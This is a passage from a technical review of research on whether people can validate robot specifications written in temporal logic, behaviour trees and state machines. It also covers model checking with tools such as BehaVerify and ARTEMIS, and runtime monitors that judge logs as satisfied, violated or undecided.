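F[0,10] (x = 5 ∧ y = 2) ∧ F[0,20] (x = 1) ∧ G[0,20] ¬(x = 3 ∧ y = 2)

In structured English, it becomes:

```
At some time from 0 to 10:    x = 5 and y = 2
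AND at some time from 0 to 20:    x = 1
AND at every time from 0 to 20:    not (x = 3 and y = 2)
```

The third answer is correct. The specification is invalid because it allows a losing plan. The robot starts in the left-hand column, so it satisfies the second line at time 0. It can then go round the red player, reach the flag at time 6 and stay there for the rest of the game. To rule this out, the specification would have to require the return to come after the pick-up, as in F[0,10] (x = 5 ∧ y = 2 ∧ F[0,10] (x = 1)), where the inner interval starts when the robot reaches the flag. If the first deadline were 5 instead of 10, the second answer would be correct, because the shortest route round the red player takes six moves.

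On average, participants judged 13.6 of their 30 cases correctly (45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points). Choosing at random among the three answers would have averaged about 33 per cent, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged about 50 per cent.

Participants accepted specifications more often than they rejected them, both when the specifications were valid and when they allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the invented item, such a person would soon find the route round the red player and back, and answer "valid". Wrongly accepting a specification is the more dangerous error in oversight, because the person approves a rule that permits the outcome it was meant to prevent.

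The format of the specification made no significant difference. Participants tended to prefer structured English, but they did no better with it. That version replaced the logical symbols with words, so unfamiliar notation cannot fully explain the errors. Length and nesting had no significant effect either, although the longest specification had only 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets, none longer than a paragraph, were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

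Participants who rated themselves more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 most familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so a manager who asked one of them to approve a rule could not have used that person's confidence to judge whether the approval was sound. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

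### Working through example plans

The same laboratory then tested whether people would do better if they worked through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, borrowed active learning from education, a method in which students carry out tasks with the material instead of only reading it. Their game had a simpler goal, which was for the robot to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

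A control group only gave answers. Two other groups had to support each answer by steering the robot through example plans. To answer "valid", they had to produce three plans that satisfied the specification and won. To answer "invalid", they needed one plan that satisfied it and lost. Only one of these two groups had a runtime monitor (a program that compares a system's events with a stated property), which rejected any plan that broke the specification.

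Participants who produced examples and received feedback were 67 per cent accurate, compared with 66 per cent for those who produced examples without feedback and 62 per cent for the control group. These differences were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Participants who produced examples took 36 to 40 minutes on average, compared with 20 minutes for the control group. The groups were small, with 16 to 18 people each before the researchers excluded eight who had given up. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a range of −6 to +16 percentage points for the benefit of examples with feedback, so the experiment could have missed a useful gain.

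In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the example plans submitted did not satisfy the specification, which suggests that many participants had misread it or ignored part of it. But even those who followed the rules correctly could reach the wrong conclusion. When the specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with plans that satisfied it. The procedure may have contributed, because a person who thought a specification was valid had to find only three winning plans, and an invalid specification can allow many. One participant instead imagined that the robot wanted to get caught, then checked whether the rules would prevent it.

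It would be a mistake to read the rise from 45 to 65 per cent as progress, because the two experiments set different tasks:

| | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random choice | 33% | 50% |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols in a specification | 17–49 | 43–97 |
| Goal of the game | Fetch a flag, bring it home, avoid red players | Reach a target in 30 steps, keep clear of red players |
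| Mean accuracy | 45% | 65% |

Random choice alone would produce a gap of 17 points. Participants scored 12 points above chance in the first experiment and 15 points above it in the second, but this comparison is also unfair. The later specifications were longer, which should have made them harder, but the goal was simpler and the analysis left out people who had given up. Only a comparison within one experiment, such as between the control group and the groups with examples, can isolate the effect of a method.

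### Common misreadings of temporal logic

To validate a specification, a person has to understand each rule and then think through all the behaviour that the rules allow together. Errors can arise at the first step, which Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied separately in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022). They used short formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a run as a sequence of states. They began the project after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and the audience, which knew something about it, did not notice.

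The four rounds of surveys covered 158 students of applied logic and 29 researchers who had already used LTL. In the later rounds, participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and decided whether a particular run satisfied a formula. The students got about 23 per cent of their translations into English wrong, and the researchers 15 per cent. For translations from English into formulas, the figures were 47 and 28 per cent. Writing rules is harder than reading them, so supervisors who need to request a new rule face a harder task than those who only have to read existing ones.

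People misread the word "until" in two ways. Suppose a rule for the pick-and-place robot is "robot at charger until battery full". In LTL, this means that the battery eventually becomes full and that the robot is at the charger at every moment before then. Some people overlook the first requirement and accept a run in which a broken charger never fills the battery. The 57 students in the second round gave 29 answers with this error when they judged particular runs. Other people believe that the robot has to leave as soon as the battery is full, but the formula allows it to stay. A supervisor with that belief might see a fault in a robot that was following its rule.

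The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Under the earlier rule, whenever the battery is below 30 per cent, the robot must reach the charger within 120 seconds. Without "always" at the front, the rule applies only to the first moment of the run. A robot that starts with a full battery then satisfies the rule even if it later runs flat in the middle of an aisle. In everyday English, "if the battery is low, the robot goes to the charger" already implies "always", so the omission is easy to make and hard to notice.

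Even experts make these errors, and in more than one version of the logic. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues again found several mistakes among them in a follow-up study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, which covered both infinite runs and runs that end.

Restricting rules to a fixed set of English sentences reduces some of these problems and creates others. HanforPL is a specification language whose sentences look like ordinary English but translate exactly into formulas. *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, analyses 36 people's answers to 68 yes-or-no questions about whether timing diagrams satisfied such sentences. The 36 were mainly computer scientists and requirements engineers. Those without training in the language answered 75 per cent correctly and those with some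 training 79 per cent, where guessing would give 50. People with experience in formal logic scored much higher, while experience in requirements engineering made no significant difference.

Performance varied greatly with the wording. Nearly everyone understood "it is always the case that R holds". Another requirement was "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second", where R could be a low battery and S a warning light. In one diagram, R and S were both true from the start. This satisfies the requirement, but only 47 per cent of participants said so, perhaps because they expected an effect to come after its cause. The phrase "once R becomes satisfied" formally requires R to change from false to true, and when a diagram began with R already true, at most 17 per cent answered correctly. Henkel and colleagues deliberately included many such edge cases, so their averages probably understate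 how well people read common requirements. The familiar wording still has a drawback for supervisors, because nothing in it shows that the formal meaning differs from the everyday one.

### Behaviour trees and state machines

The evidence on models that robots execute looks more favourable but is weaker. Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines*, ran a controlled experiment in which end-users specified robot missions in both forms. Participants rated both above the midpoint of a five-point scale for comprehension, with little difference between them, and rated state machines slightly higher for overall usability. The researchers concluded that end-users need basic training in both forms, in programming and in robotics, and that the editing tools need better interfaces.

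A rating above 3 out of 5 means that people felt they understood the model, but it does not show whether they could predict what a robot would do in a given situation. The raters were also writing missions with particular tools, whereas a supervisor usually reads a mission someone else wrote. A confusing menu in one of those tools might affect the ratings without mattering to a supervisor.

Ghzouli and colleagues studied practitioners in a manuscript still under review in September 2026. One of the team visited a Swedish vehicle manufacturer weekly for three months and helped a safety expert and an industrial researcher introduce behaviour trees. Neither had used behaviour trees before, but both found them easier to understand than the state machines in the company's previous tool. The safety expert said that a tree let people add the requirements of operators and safety staff early.

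This comparison is weak evidence about trees and state machines in general. The company's old tool used a planning algorithm to generate sequences of actions, was poorly documented and no longer had a working graphical display, whereas the new software had one. The two participants also had a researcher at hand to explain behaviour trees. Any of these differences could account for their preference.

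The researchers then surveyed 34 practitioners who had used behaviour trees, 23 of them from industry. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 79 per cent agreed that trees make decision-making logic more readable, and 72 per cent said that trees had improved people's understanding of robot missions. Three respondents reported a negative effect on understanding, either because they were comparing trees with state machines or because they had introduced trees to a new audience. Two said that it takes time to learn how ticks determine the flow of execution, but that the effort is worthwhile. Iovino and colleagues likewise expected operators to need more training to follow a tree than a state machine.

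Trees also seemed to help people talk to one another. Of the respondents, 57 per cent reported better communication among the people involved in a project, 43 per cent noticed no difference and none reported a decline. One respondent said that less technical colleagues appreciated the diagram, while another found that it helped conversations with developers but made no difference to anyone else. If the second respondent's experience held in the warehouse, a tree would not improve communication with the night supervisor, who is not a developer.

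The survey probably overstates the benefits. Ghzouli and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn and a forum for robotics developers and excluded people who had never used a behaviour tree. Practitioners who had tried trees and abandoned them were less likely to respond, and supervisors who only watch robots were outside the target group. The answers are good evidence that engineers who work with trees value them for explanation, but they provide little evidence about what other people understand.

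Siu's experiment gives a reason not to substitute ratings for tests. Its participants preferred one format without performing better in it, and the most experienced participants were confident even when they were wrong. Nobody has shown that ratings of behaviour trees mislead in the same way, but a fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could give people a tree or an equivalent state machine, describe a situation, ask what the robot will do next and compare their answers with what it does. They could then ask the same people how well they thought they had understood the model.

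### How far the results apply to supervision

The experiments on temporal logic used small grid worlds, which could make supervision look easier or harder than it is. Real robots follow more rules in less predictable surroundings, so their supervisors have more to consider. But participants were new to the game, whereas a warehouse supervisor knows which aisles are narrow and where people work. That knowledge might help supervisors spot a bad rule, though it might also lead them to read their own assumptions into the wording.

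Training was also brief. In both validation experiments, people learned the notation and took the test within a single study, while much of the research that supports active learning follows students for a semester or longer. Siu and colleagues cite earlier work on Z, another specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. They also note that training in formal methods seldom includes checking specifications by hand. Auditors and quality inspectors, who look for ways people or products could break a rule, might be better at it, but neither experiment tested this.

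A more basic limit is that the participants judged constraints, and confirming that a constraint is safe means considering every plan it allows. A behaviour tree selects one action, given the situation and what its memory nodes have stored. Predicting the robot's next action from a tree may therefore be much easier than the task in these experiments, and a low validation score is weak evidence against using trees to monitor a running robot. Checking a tree before deployment is closer to the experimental task, because the reader has to think of every situation the robot might meet. The warehouse robot's designers missed the fire exit even though its charging rule is easy to read.

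Participants also had little or no help from software. When a goal is as definite as winning a game, a computer can search for a plan that violates it. The experimenters used such goals because they needed correct answers for scoring, and treated them as a substitute for wishes that are hard to formalise. In practice, software could do part of the work, such as finding and displaying a counterexample (a run in which a property fails), and leave people with questions they can answer more reliably, as the discussion of checks before deployment explains.

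Two lines of work suggest that people without logical training can cope with these models if an interface prompts them with the right questions. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested ASQ-IT, an interface for asking about the behaviour of a simulated driving agent. Internally, each query was a temporal-logic formula. Participants with no training in logic could match queries to descriptions of behaviour, and vice versa. Their errors included confusing "behind" with "in front of", and some ignored the constraints in a query altogether. But choosing the right description from four options is much easier than deciding whether a rule is safe in every case.

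The other line of work has people judge examples instead of formulas. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026), Prasad, Austen and colleagues describe a tool called PICK. A person states a requirement in ordinary language, and a language model proposes several formulas for it. PICK then finds a run that satisfies one candidate but violates another. The person says whether that run is acceptable, which counts against one of the two formulas, and the process continues until one candidate or none is left. For the charger rule, PICK might show a robot that stays at the charger after its battery is full. By saying whether that is allowed, the person shows which of the two readings of "until" they mean, even if they don't know there are two.

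In the experiments, this worked significantly better than showing people the candidate formulas, and it helped reveal cases where no candidate was right. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of the method in which participants knew essentially nothing about LTL and only classified runs. They needed a median of 8 to 13 classifications, depending on the problem, which is a modest amount of work for a rule that may govern a robot for years. But because the runs come from differences between the candidates, the person may never see a fault that all the candidates share. If every proposed rule for the warehouse robot ignored fire exits, PICK would not choose runs to test for that.

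## Checking the model before deployment

### Looking for hazards action by action

The simplest check on a behaviour model is for people to read it together and ask what could go wrong. Most industrial robots in the European Union already need a risk assessment. A common method is failure mode and effects analysis, in which assessors list how each part of a system could fail, why, with what effects, and what to do about it. Assessors usually rely on data and experience from earlier projects, but a new kind of robot has no such history.

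Ghzouli, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment*, based the analysis on a behaviour tree instead. Their team included a safety expert from a vehicle manufacturer, where assessments tended to come late because people struggled to understand robot missions at the design stage. The robot was an arm on an overhead gantry that picks parts from boxes and puts them on a trolley, in an area it shares with human operators. The assessors went through the tree one action at a time. For "pick", they recorded the following:

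| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What must already be true? | The box has been scanned, the right gripper is attached and an order has arrived |
| How can the action fail? | The arm does not pick up the item, or drops it |
| What are the effects? | Delay |
| What are the causes? | An inaccurate grasping point or a worn gripper |
| How would anyone find out? | A force sensor shows whether the gripper holds an item, or the operator notices |
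| What should happen then? | After a set number of attempts, the robot stops and notifies the operator |

The assessors then copied the answers into the "pick" node in Groot, a graphical editor for behaviour trees, so that the programmer who wrote the action would see them. They left out the usual scores for severity and likelihood, because nobody has the data for them at such an early stage.

Five practitioners from four companies tried the method in one-hour sessions, thinking aloud as they analysed the "place" action. None had worked with behaviour trees before. All five found the tree a helpful starting point, but two who already knew the robot hardly used it and thought it too simple. For two others, the tree may have narrowed the search for hazards, and the researcher had to remind them that they could add to it. Four wanted more detail, although one of them expected that a bigger tree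 would take longer to understand and might confuse people. Three at first failed to copy all their findings into the editor, so a known hazard could be lost before anyone writes the code.

The participants rated the tree as more useful for displaying and communicating risks than for identifying them. Ghzouli and colleagues have not yet compared the method with a conventional assessment, so nobody knows whether it helps people find more hazards. The participants also came from the researchers' contacts. But the study shows that people new to behaviour trees can work with one after a short introduction, at least when the tree is small.

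The method starts from actions that fail, so it can miss hazards like the one on the night the warehouse robot blocked the fire exit. No action failed that night. The hazard arose because two correct rules applied in the same place. An assessor might think of that combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of rules, and computers are better than people at working through them.

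### Searching every possible run

Model checking is an automatic search through everything a model can do. An engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a property in temporal logic. The model checker treats each combination of variable values as a state and draws an arrow from one state to another if the system can move from the first to the second. It then searches this graph for a run that violates the property. If it finds one, it returns that run as a counterexample. Otherwise, the property holds for the model.

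A very small model of the warehouse robot needs three variables: its location (delivery route, aisle 4 or charger), its battery (sufficient or low) and whether a person is within two metres. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The robot's rules determine what it does in each one. The surroundings are less predictable, so the engineer lets a person arrive or leave at any step, and some states have several arrows leading out of them. The property is that whenever the robot is in aisle 4, it eventually leaves:

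G (aisle 4 → F ¬aisle 4)

As before, G means "at every time" and F "at some time", here without deadlines. The checker finds this counterexample:

| Step | Location | Battery | Person near | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delivery route | Sufficient | No | Deliver the pallet |
| 1 | Delivery route | Low | No | Drive to the charger |
| 2 | Aisle 4 | Low | Yes | Stop |
| 3, 4, 5 … | Aisle 4 | Low | Yes | Stop |

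The run ends in a loop, because only an endless run can show that something never happens.

The software looks for a bad run, whereas participants in the validation experiments had to look for a losing plan themselves. The supervisor only has to say whether that run would be acceptable, so a shift manager who has never seen a formula can do it.

The result depends on what the engineer put in the model. If the model assumed that people always move away after a while, the robot would pass. If it treated the drive to the charger as a single step, as the robot's behaviour model does, aisle 4 would not appear in the graph and the checker could not find the problem. Nobody would have checked for this problem without first thinking that a robot might get stuck in an aisle.

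Checkers have found similar conflicts between rules in published examples, including a Mars rover that unfolds solar panels to charge its battery and should fold them during a storm. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025) translates the rover's behaviour tree into a formal language and builds a graph of about 20,000 states in half a second. The checker found a state in which a storm hits the rover with its panels open. Serbinowska and colleagues checked a related property with BehaVerify, their tool for behaviour trees, and traced the conflict to low power taking priority over hibernation.

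### What will happen and what can still happen

The property above is in LTL, so it holds if every run satisfies it. Computation tree logic (CTL) instead describes how possible futures branch from each state. Its formulas combine F and G with A, meaning "on all runs from here", or E, meaning "on at least one run from here".

Serbinowska and colleagues illustrate the difference with a "drunken drone" on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. At each tick it moves north, south, east or west without any plan, and when it reaches its goal, it gets a new one. Two properties sound alike:

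- AG AF goal: the drone always eventually reaches its goal. LTL expresses the same idea as G F goal.
- AG EF goal: wherever the drone is, it can still reach its goal. LTL has no equivalent formula.

The first is false, because the drone can alternate between moving north and south forever, and the checker can return that run. The second is true, because from any square some series of moves leads to the goal.

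A counterexample to the first kind of property may also be extremely unlikely, because the checker explores possible moves without assigning them probabilities. A drone that actually chose its moves at random would eventually reach the goal with probability 1, so an engineer might reasonably accept a failure of the first kind of property. The second kind is useful for finding traps, such as a position from which a robot cannot get back to its charger, but it can give false reassurance. The warehouse robot satisfies "wherever it is, it can still leave aisle 4" because the person might walk away, and it would still satisfy this property if it spent the whole night in front of the fire exit.

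### Compressing a tick into one transition

Real behaviour trees have far more states than the warehouse example. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues, 2024) sets out what each state must contain if the checker follows a tree node by node, namely the active node, the status of every node and the values of all variables. Each node has four possible statuses (the three return values and "not yet returned in this tick"), so a tree with n nodes has up to n × 4ⁿ combinations for each setting of the variables. For ten nodes that is about 10.5 million, although a run can reach only some of them. The variables must also have a limited range, because a tree that can store integers of any size is as powerful as a general-purpose computer, and no algorithm can answer every question about what such a tree will do.

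BehaVerify avoids most of these states by calculating the result of a whole tick at once, a technique its developers call fastforwarding. Suppose a sequence in the pick-and-place robot's tree handles failed grasps. Its first child adds 1 to a count n, its second tests whether n is at least 3, and its third alerts the supervisor and resets n to 0. BehaVerify gives n a separate name at each stage of the tick:

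- n₀ is the value when the tick starts.
- n₁ = n₀ + 1.
- n₂ = 0 if n₁ ≥ 3, and otherwise n₂ = n₁.

The next tick starts with n₂. If two grasps have already failed, then n₀ = 2, n₁ = 3 and n₂ = 0, and the graph has a single arrow from 2 to 0. A node-by-node model would take eight steps, seven for visits to the four nodes and one for changes in the surroundings. The stages need no extra states in this example because each is a formula based on the one before.

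Shortcuts in model checking often discard information, so someone has to prove that the simplified model gives the right answers. Serbinowska and colleagues argue that fastforwarding discards nothing a property can refer to. Within a tick, each node runs at most once and in a fixed order, so there are no loops and a formula can give the exact result. If a node makes an unpredictable choice, each option becomes a separate arrow. A property can still refer to a value in the middle of a tick by naming its stage. Every tick of the original tree therefore has a matching arrow in the compressed graph, and vice versa. This relationship, called bisimulation, guarantees that the same LTL and CTL properties hold in both.

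The proof relies on the developers' definition of a tick, in which nodes return immediately and the surroundings change only between ticks. It doesn't cover what happens on a real robot when a battery reading changes while the tree is being evaluated, or when a slow condition delays everything after it.

To measure the benefit, the developers ran both encodings in the same tool on a series of growing test trees. The times are in seconds on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes:

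| Nodes | CTL, whole tick | CTL, node by node | LTL, whole tick | LTL, node by node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 3.54 |
| 135 | 0.06 | 4.62 | 1.31 | 35.49 |
| 263 | 0.11 | 53.03 | 4.27 | over 300 |
| 2,055 | 2.24 | over 300 | 153.65 | over 300 |

The compressed model and the node-by-node version gave the same verdict in every case where the node-by-node version finished. At 263 nodes, the compressed model had about 1,000 possible states, while the node-by-node version had a 69-digit number of them.

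The number of states after compression depends on a tree's variables and their ranges. The test trees had only a counter and one true-or-false value, so BehaVerify may take longer than a few seconds to check other trees of 2,055 nodes. It took 87 seconds to check a single property of a drone's tree with fewer than fifty nodes, because the model included the drone's position in three dimensions.

Checking whole ticks also creates a new way to write a property incorrectly. Suppose a robot must not complete a grasp before an operator confirms it, but the grasp comes before the confirmation in the tree. The grasp can then succeed first, with the confirmation following in the same tick. The formula "no grasp succeeds until the confirmation succeeds" allows this because "until" places no restriction on the tick in which the confirmation arrives. Serbinowska and colleagues (2024) recommend using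 the strong release operator instead, which also rules out the grasp in that tick. People already misread "until" in simpler settings, so they could easily miss this error.

### A drone that does not land

Ingrand programmed the drone used in that 87-second test to survey an area, and checked its behaviour tree with his own tool. The drone's battery level can be good, low or critical. The drone should fly to a charging station if the level is low and land at once if it is critical. Ingrand's computer took an hour and a quarter to build a graph of 49 million states. The checker then proved all the properties he had written for the mission, including that the drone never flies above six metres and that a critical battery leads to a landing.

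Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt the tree in BehaVerify and wrote their own battery property, which requires the landing action to be active whenever the main part of the tree is active and the battery is critical. BehaVerify found a counterexample to this property.

The fault involves two ticks. In the first, the tree measures the battery, finds that it is low but not critical, and starts the flight to the charging station. The flight returns "running", and the sequence that contains these steps has memory, so it stores its position. By the next tick, the battery is critical, but the sequence resumes at the flight and skips both the measurement and the test for a critical battery.

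BehaVerify can draw a counterexample as one picture per tick. Each node shows the status it returned, and a box at the side lists the values at the start of the tick. For Ingrand's tree, with some helper nodes left out, the second tick would look roughly like this:

```
At start of tick: battery = critical

Reactive sequence                               running
|-- Sequence (memory): battery                  running
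|   |-- Selector: land if critical              not reached
|   |   |-- Measure battery                     not reached
|   |   |-- Condition: battery not critical?    not reached
|   |   `-- Land                                not reached
|   |-- Condition: battery not critical?        not reached
|   `-- Selector: recharge if low               running
|       |-- Condition: battery good?            not reached
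|       `-- Fly to charging station             running
|-- Selector: land if position lost             not reached
`-- Sequence: survey mission                    not reached
```

A reader can see the cause without knowing temporal logic. The battery is critical, the landing action was never reached, and the only active leaf is the flight to the charging station. The checker's raw output contains the same facts, but in a long list of variables that only someone who knows the encoding can understand. The pictures look like a clear improvement, though their developers report no experiment with users.

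Ingrand had also correctly proved that the tree reaches the landing action within two units of time whenever the node that measures the battery has just finished with the reading "critical". In the faulty tick the measuring node never runs, so this property doesn't apply. The fault came to light only because someone wrote a version without the condition that the node has just finished. In English, both versions could be described as "if the battery is critical, the drone lands".

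A likely fix is to use a sequence without memory, so that every tick starts with a fresh measurement. Serbinowska and colleagues rewrote the tree in this reactive style, which also cut the reachable states from about 7.5 million to 95,000 and the height check from 87 seconds to half a second. No checker can settle whether a drone with a critical battery should land where it is, even ten metres from the charger or above a road, because that is a question of validation.

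Their comparison of the two tools has two limitations. Ingrand's checker timed out on the height property, but the limit was five minutes, far less than he had originally allowed. The rebuilt tree is also only a close equivalent of the original, because the two tools follow libraries that handle memory differently.

That mismatch is an example of a wider problem. A proof about a model applies to a robot only if the robot's software behaves like the model. The translator that produces the model may have bugs, and Ingrand acknowledges that his may. To narrow the gap, he runs the formal model on the drone in place of an ordinary behaviour-tree library, while BehaVerify generates Python code from the file it checks. Both tools can also produce runtime monitors, and BehaVerify accepts trees in which neural networks make some of the decisions. But Ingrand's proof does not cover the code inside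 an action, such as the C++ function that lands the drone. His checker allows each action to succeed, fail or keep running at any tick. This is cautious, because it includes outcomes that could never occur in practice, but it cannot verify that the drone has landed when the landing action returns success.

### Turning plain-language requirements into properties

A checker checks only the requirements it is given, so these must be translated into logic correctly. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a system that uses a language model for the translation and has a person judge examples of the result.

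One of their test requirements concerns an aircraft's autopilot. If the aircraft exceeds its sensor limits while the pilot is not in control and the autopilot is working, the system must "latch an autopilot pullup". This leaves open when the pull-up should start and how long it should last. ARTEMIS resolves such questions in four steps:

1. A language model splits the requirement into parts and rewrites each in structured English, a restricted set of phrases with exact meanings. It offers several versions where the wording is ambiguous. "Upon" exceeding the limit, for instance, means only the first time, while "whenever" means every time.
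2. The user confirms that the parts together still say what the original said.
3. For each part, ARTEMIS generates short example runs that fit some versions and not others. The user accepts or rejects each run, which eliminates the versions that disagree.
4. The surviving versions combine into one requirement in structured English, which converts to temporal logic by fixed rules.

The third step resembles PICK, which also has people judge runs instead of formulas, but ARTEMIS tests one part at a time, which keeps the runs simpler. A run for the pull-up shows only whether the aircraft is pulling up at each moment and leaves out the pilot, the sensors and the autopilot's condition. ARTEMIS also chooses runs that split the remaining versions as evenly as possible. The pull-up had nine versions, and three answers were enough to settle on one. An older method that compares two versions at a time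 could have needed eight. With n versions, the number of answers grows roughly as log₂ n instead of n − 1.

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements from aviation, medical ventilators, robotics and other fields. With ten attempts per requirement, it produced an acceptable formula for about one and a half times as many requirements as the best competing method. ARTEMIS needed at most 11 example runs for any requirement, while the older method needed up to 93. On average, though, the older method needed only 1.7 times as many runs.

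For about 31 of the requirements (14 per cent), the language model had not produced an acceptable formula after 1,000 attempts. The researchers added correct formulas written by experts before counting the example runs. A real user would not have had these formulas and could have ended up with the best of several wrong ones. The tests used language models from 2025, so newer ones may fail less often.

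The users were also simulated. A program accepted or rejected each run according to an expert's formula, so it never made a mistake. People do, and if a method discards half the options after every answer, a single wrong answer can eliminate the right formula. The study therefore shows how few questions ARTEMIS needs, but not how often people would end up with the formula they meant.

ARTEMIS might have helped with the drone. The requirement "if the battery is critical, the drone shall land" does not mention a measuring node, so a faithful translation would not have contained Ingrand's extra condition. ARTEMIS would not have helped with the fire exit, because that case had no requirement that it could translate.

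### Checking an agent's reasons

For a belief-desire-intention agent, which records what it takes to be true and what it has committed to doing, engineers can check its reasons as well as its actions. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, argue that the most important thing to establish is that an agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. Instead of G ¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, they check G B(¬bad), where B means "the agent believes". For a robot that searches collapsed buildings, one property takes roughly this form:

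B(found a trapped human) → F (B(the human is free) ∨ I(free the human))

If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends to free them.

This approach does not need a detailed model of the world, because the checker works out what information can reach the agent from outside and tries every combination. It also runs on the agent's actual program, which removes one source of mismatch between model and code but makes the search much slower than ordinary model checking. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, suggest translating the properties into ordinary language so that nuclear workers and regulators can check whether engineers have verified the right things. However, a translation that drops a condition can hide a lot, as the two battery properties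 show.

Dennis and colleagues make clear that the guarantee covers an agent's decisions, not their effects. A rescue robot with a faulty sensor could believe that a trapped person was free, drive away and still satisfy the property. The survey drone would be a harder case because, once it stopped measuring its battery, it would have no belief that the level was critical, and a rule about its beliefs would still hold while it kept flying.

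The approach also limits how large the decision-making agent can be. In MIRI's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said that an agent's high-level rules stay fairly transparent as their number grows, but that proof methods do not scale so well. Engineers therefore try to keep the agent small and leave tasks such as planning to separate modules. The agent then chooses among the plans those modules produce, but a proof about its choices does not show that any of the plans is good.

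## Monitoring execution against the model

A proof before deployment covers only a model and its assumptions, so the robot's behaviour still has to be checked as it works. A runtime monitor does this by comparing what the robot does with what it should do. It receives a stream of events or readings, such as "battery critical" or "landed", updates its record of each rule and reports a verdict after every entry. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes monitoring as a lightweight alternative to model checking that can handle more complex systems but gives weaker guarantees. A monitor can detect an error in time for someone to halt the robot, but its verdict does not cover runs that haven't happened.

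### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A working robot's log is always unfinished, so a rule can't always be judged true or false from it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) describes the usual three verdicts. A rule is satisfied if every possible continuation of the log would satisfy it, violated if no continuation would, and undecided otherwise.

Consider the survey drone from the checks before deployment, with the rule "after a critical battery reading, land within five ticks":

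G (battery critical → F[0,5] landed)

The drone logs its battery level only when the level changes. In this log, the drone lands in time once, later takes off with a new battery, and then fails to land.

| Tick | Log entry | Ticks left | Verdict on this deadline | Verdict on the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Battery low, flying | – | – | undecided |
| 2 | Battery critical, flying | 5 | undecided | undecided |
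| 3 | Flying | 4 | undecided | undecided |
| 4 | Flying | 3 | undecided | undecided |
| 5 | Flying | 2 | undecided | undecided |
| 6 | Landed | 1 | satisfied | undecided |
| 90 | Battery critical, flying | 5 | undecided | undecided |
| 91–94 | Flying | 4, 3, 2, 1 | undecided | undecided |
| 95 | Flying | 0 | violated | violated |

The landing at tick 6 meets the first deadline, but the rule applies to every critical reading, so the drone can still break it later. No finite log can confirm a rule like this, so a drone that follows it will always get the verdict "undecided". A display should probably show "no violation so far" instead, since a supervisor could mistake a whole night of "undecided" for a broken monitor.

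In *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues (2024) compute the verdicts with an automaton, a state machine that software generates from the rule. The monitor keeps a list of the states the automaton could be in and updates it after each entry. If the list becomes empty, no later entries can satisfy the rule, and the verdict is "violated". If the list contains an accepting state that the automaton can stay in whatever happens next, the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise it is "undecided". The software can reset the monitor after a violation, since the monitor would otherwise report the same failure forever.

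In the example, the violation comes after the drone has flown for five ticks on a critical battery, and a supervisor would want an earlier warning. The simplest remedy is to warn when two ticks are left, but some monitors calculate a warning from the state of the whole mission. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) tested one on a patrol robot whose uncertainty about each area must stay below a critical level. When the robot loitered in part of a maze and neglected two areas, the monitor raised alerts well before either area reached that level, whereas an ordinary threshold alarm reacts only when the level is reached or passed. The monitor gave no false alerts, although the researchers ran only three trials per configuration.

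### Detecting a lack of progress

Suppose a monitor checks that the warehouse robot eventually leaves aisle 4. The verdict becomes "satisfied" as soon as the robot leaves. Until then it remains "undecided", however long the robot stays, because the robot might leave at the next tick. No finite log can therefore show that the robot has violated an "eventually" requirement with no deadline.

The rule from the model-checking example, that whenever the robot is in aisle 4 it eventually leaves, is even harder to monitor. No finite log can refute it, since the robot could still leave, or confirm it, since the robot could come back and stay. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) distinguishes logs that are undecided so far from "ugly" ones, which no finite continuation can settle. For this rule every log is ugly, including an empty one. The model checker could find a violation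 because it had the whole graph, but a monitor has only the run so far.

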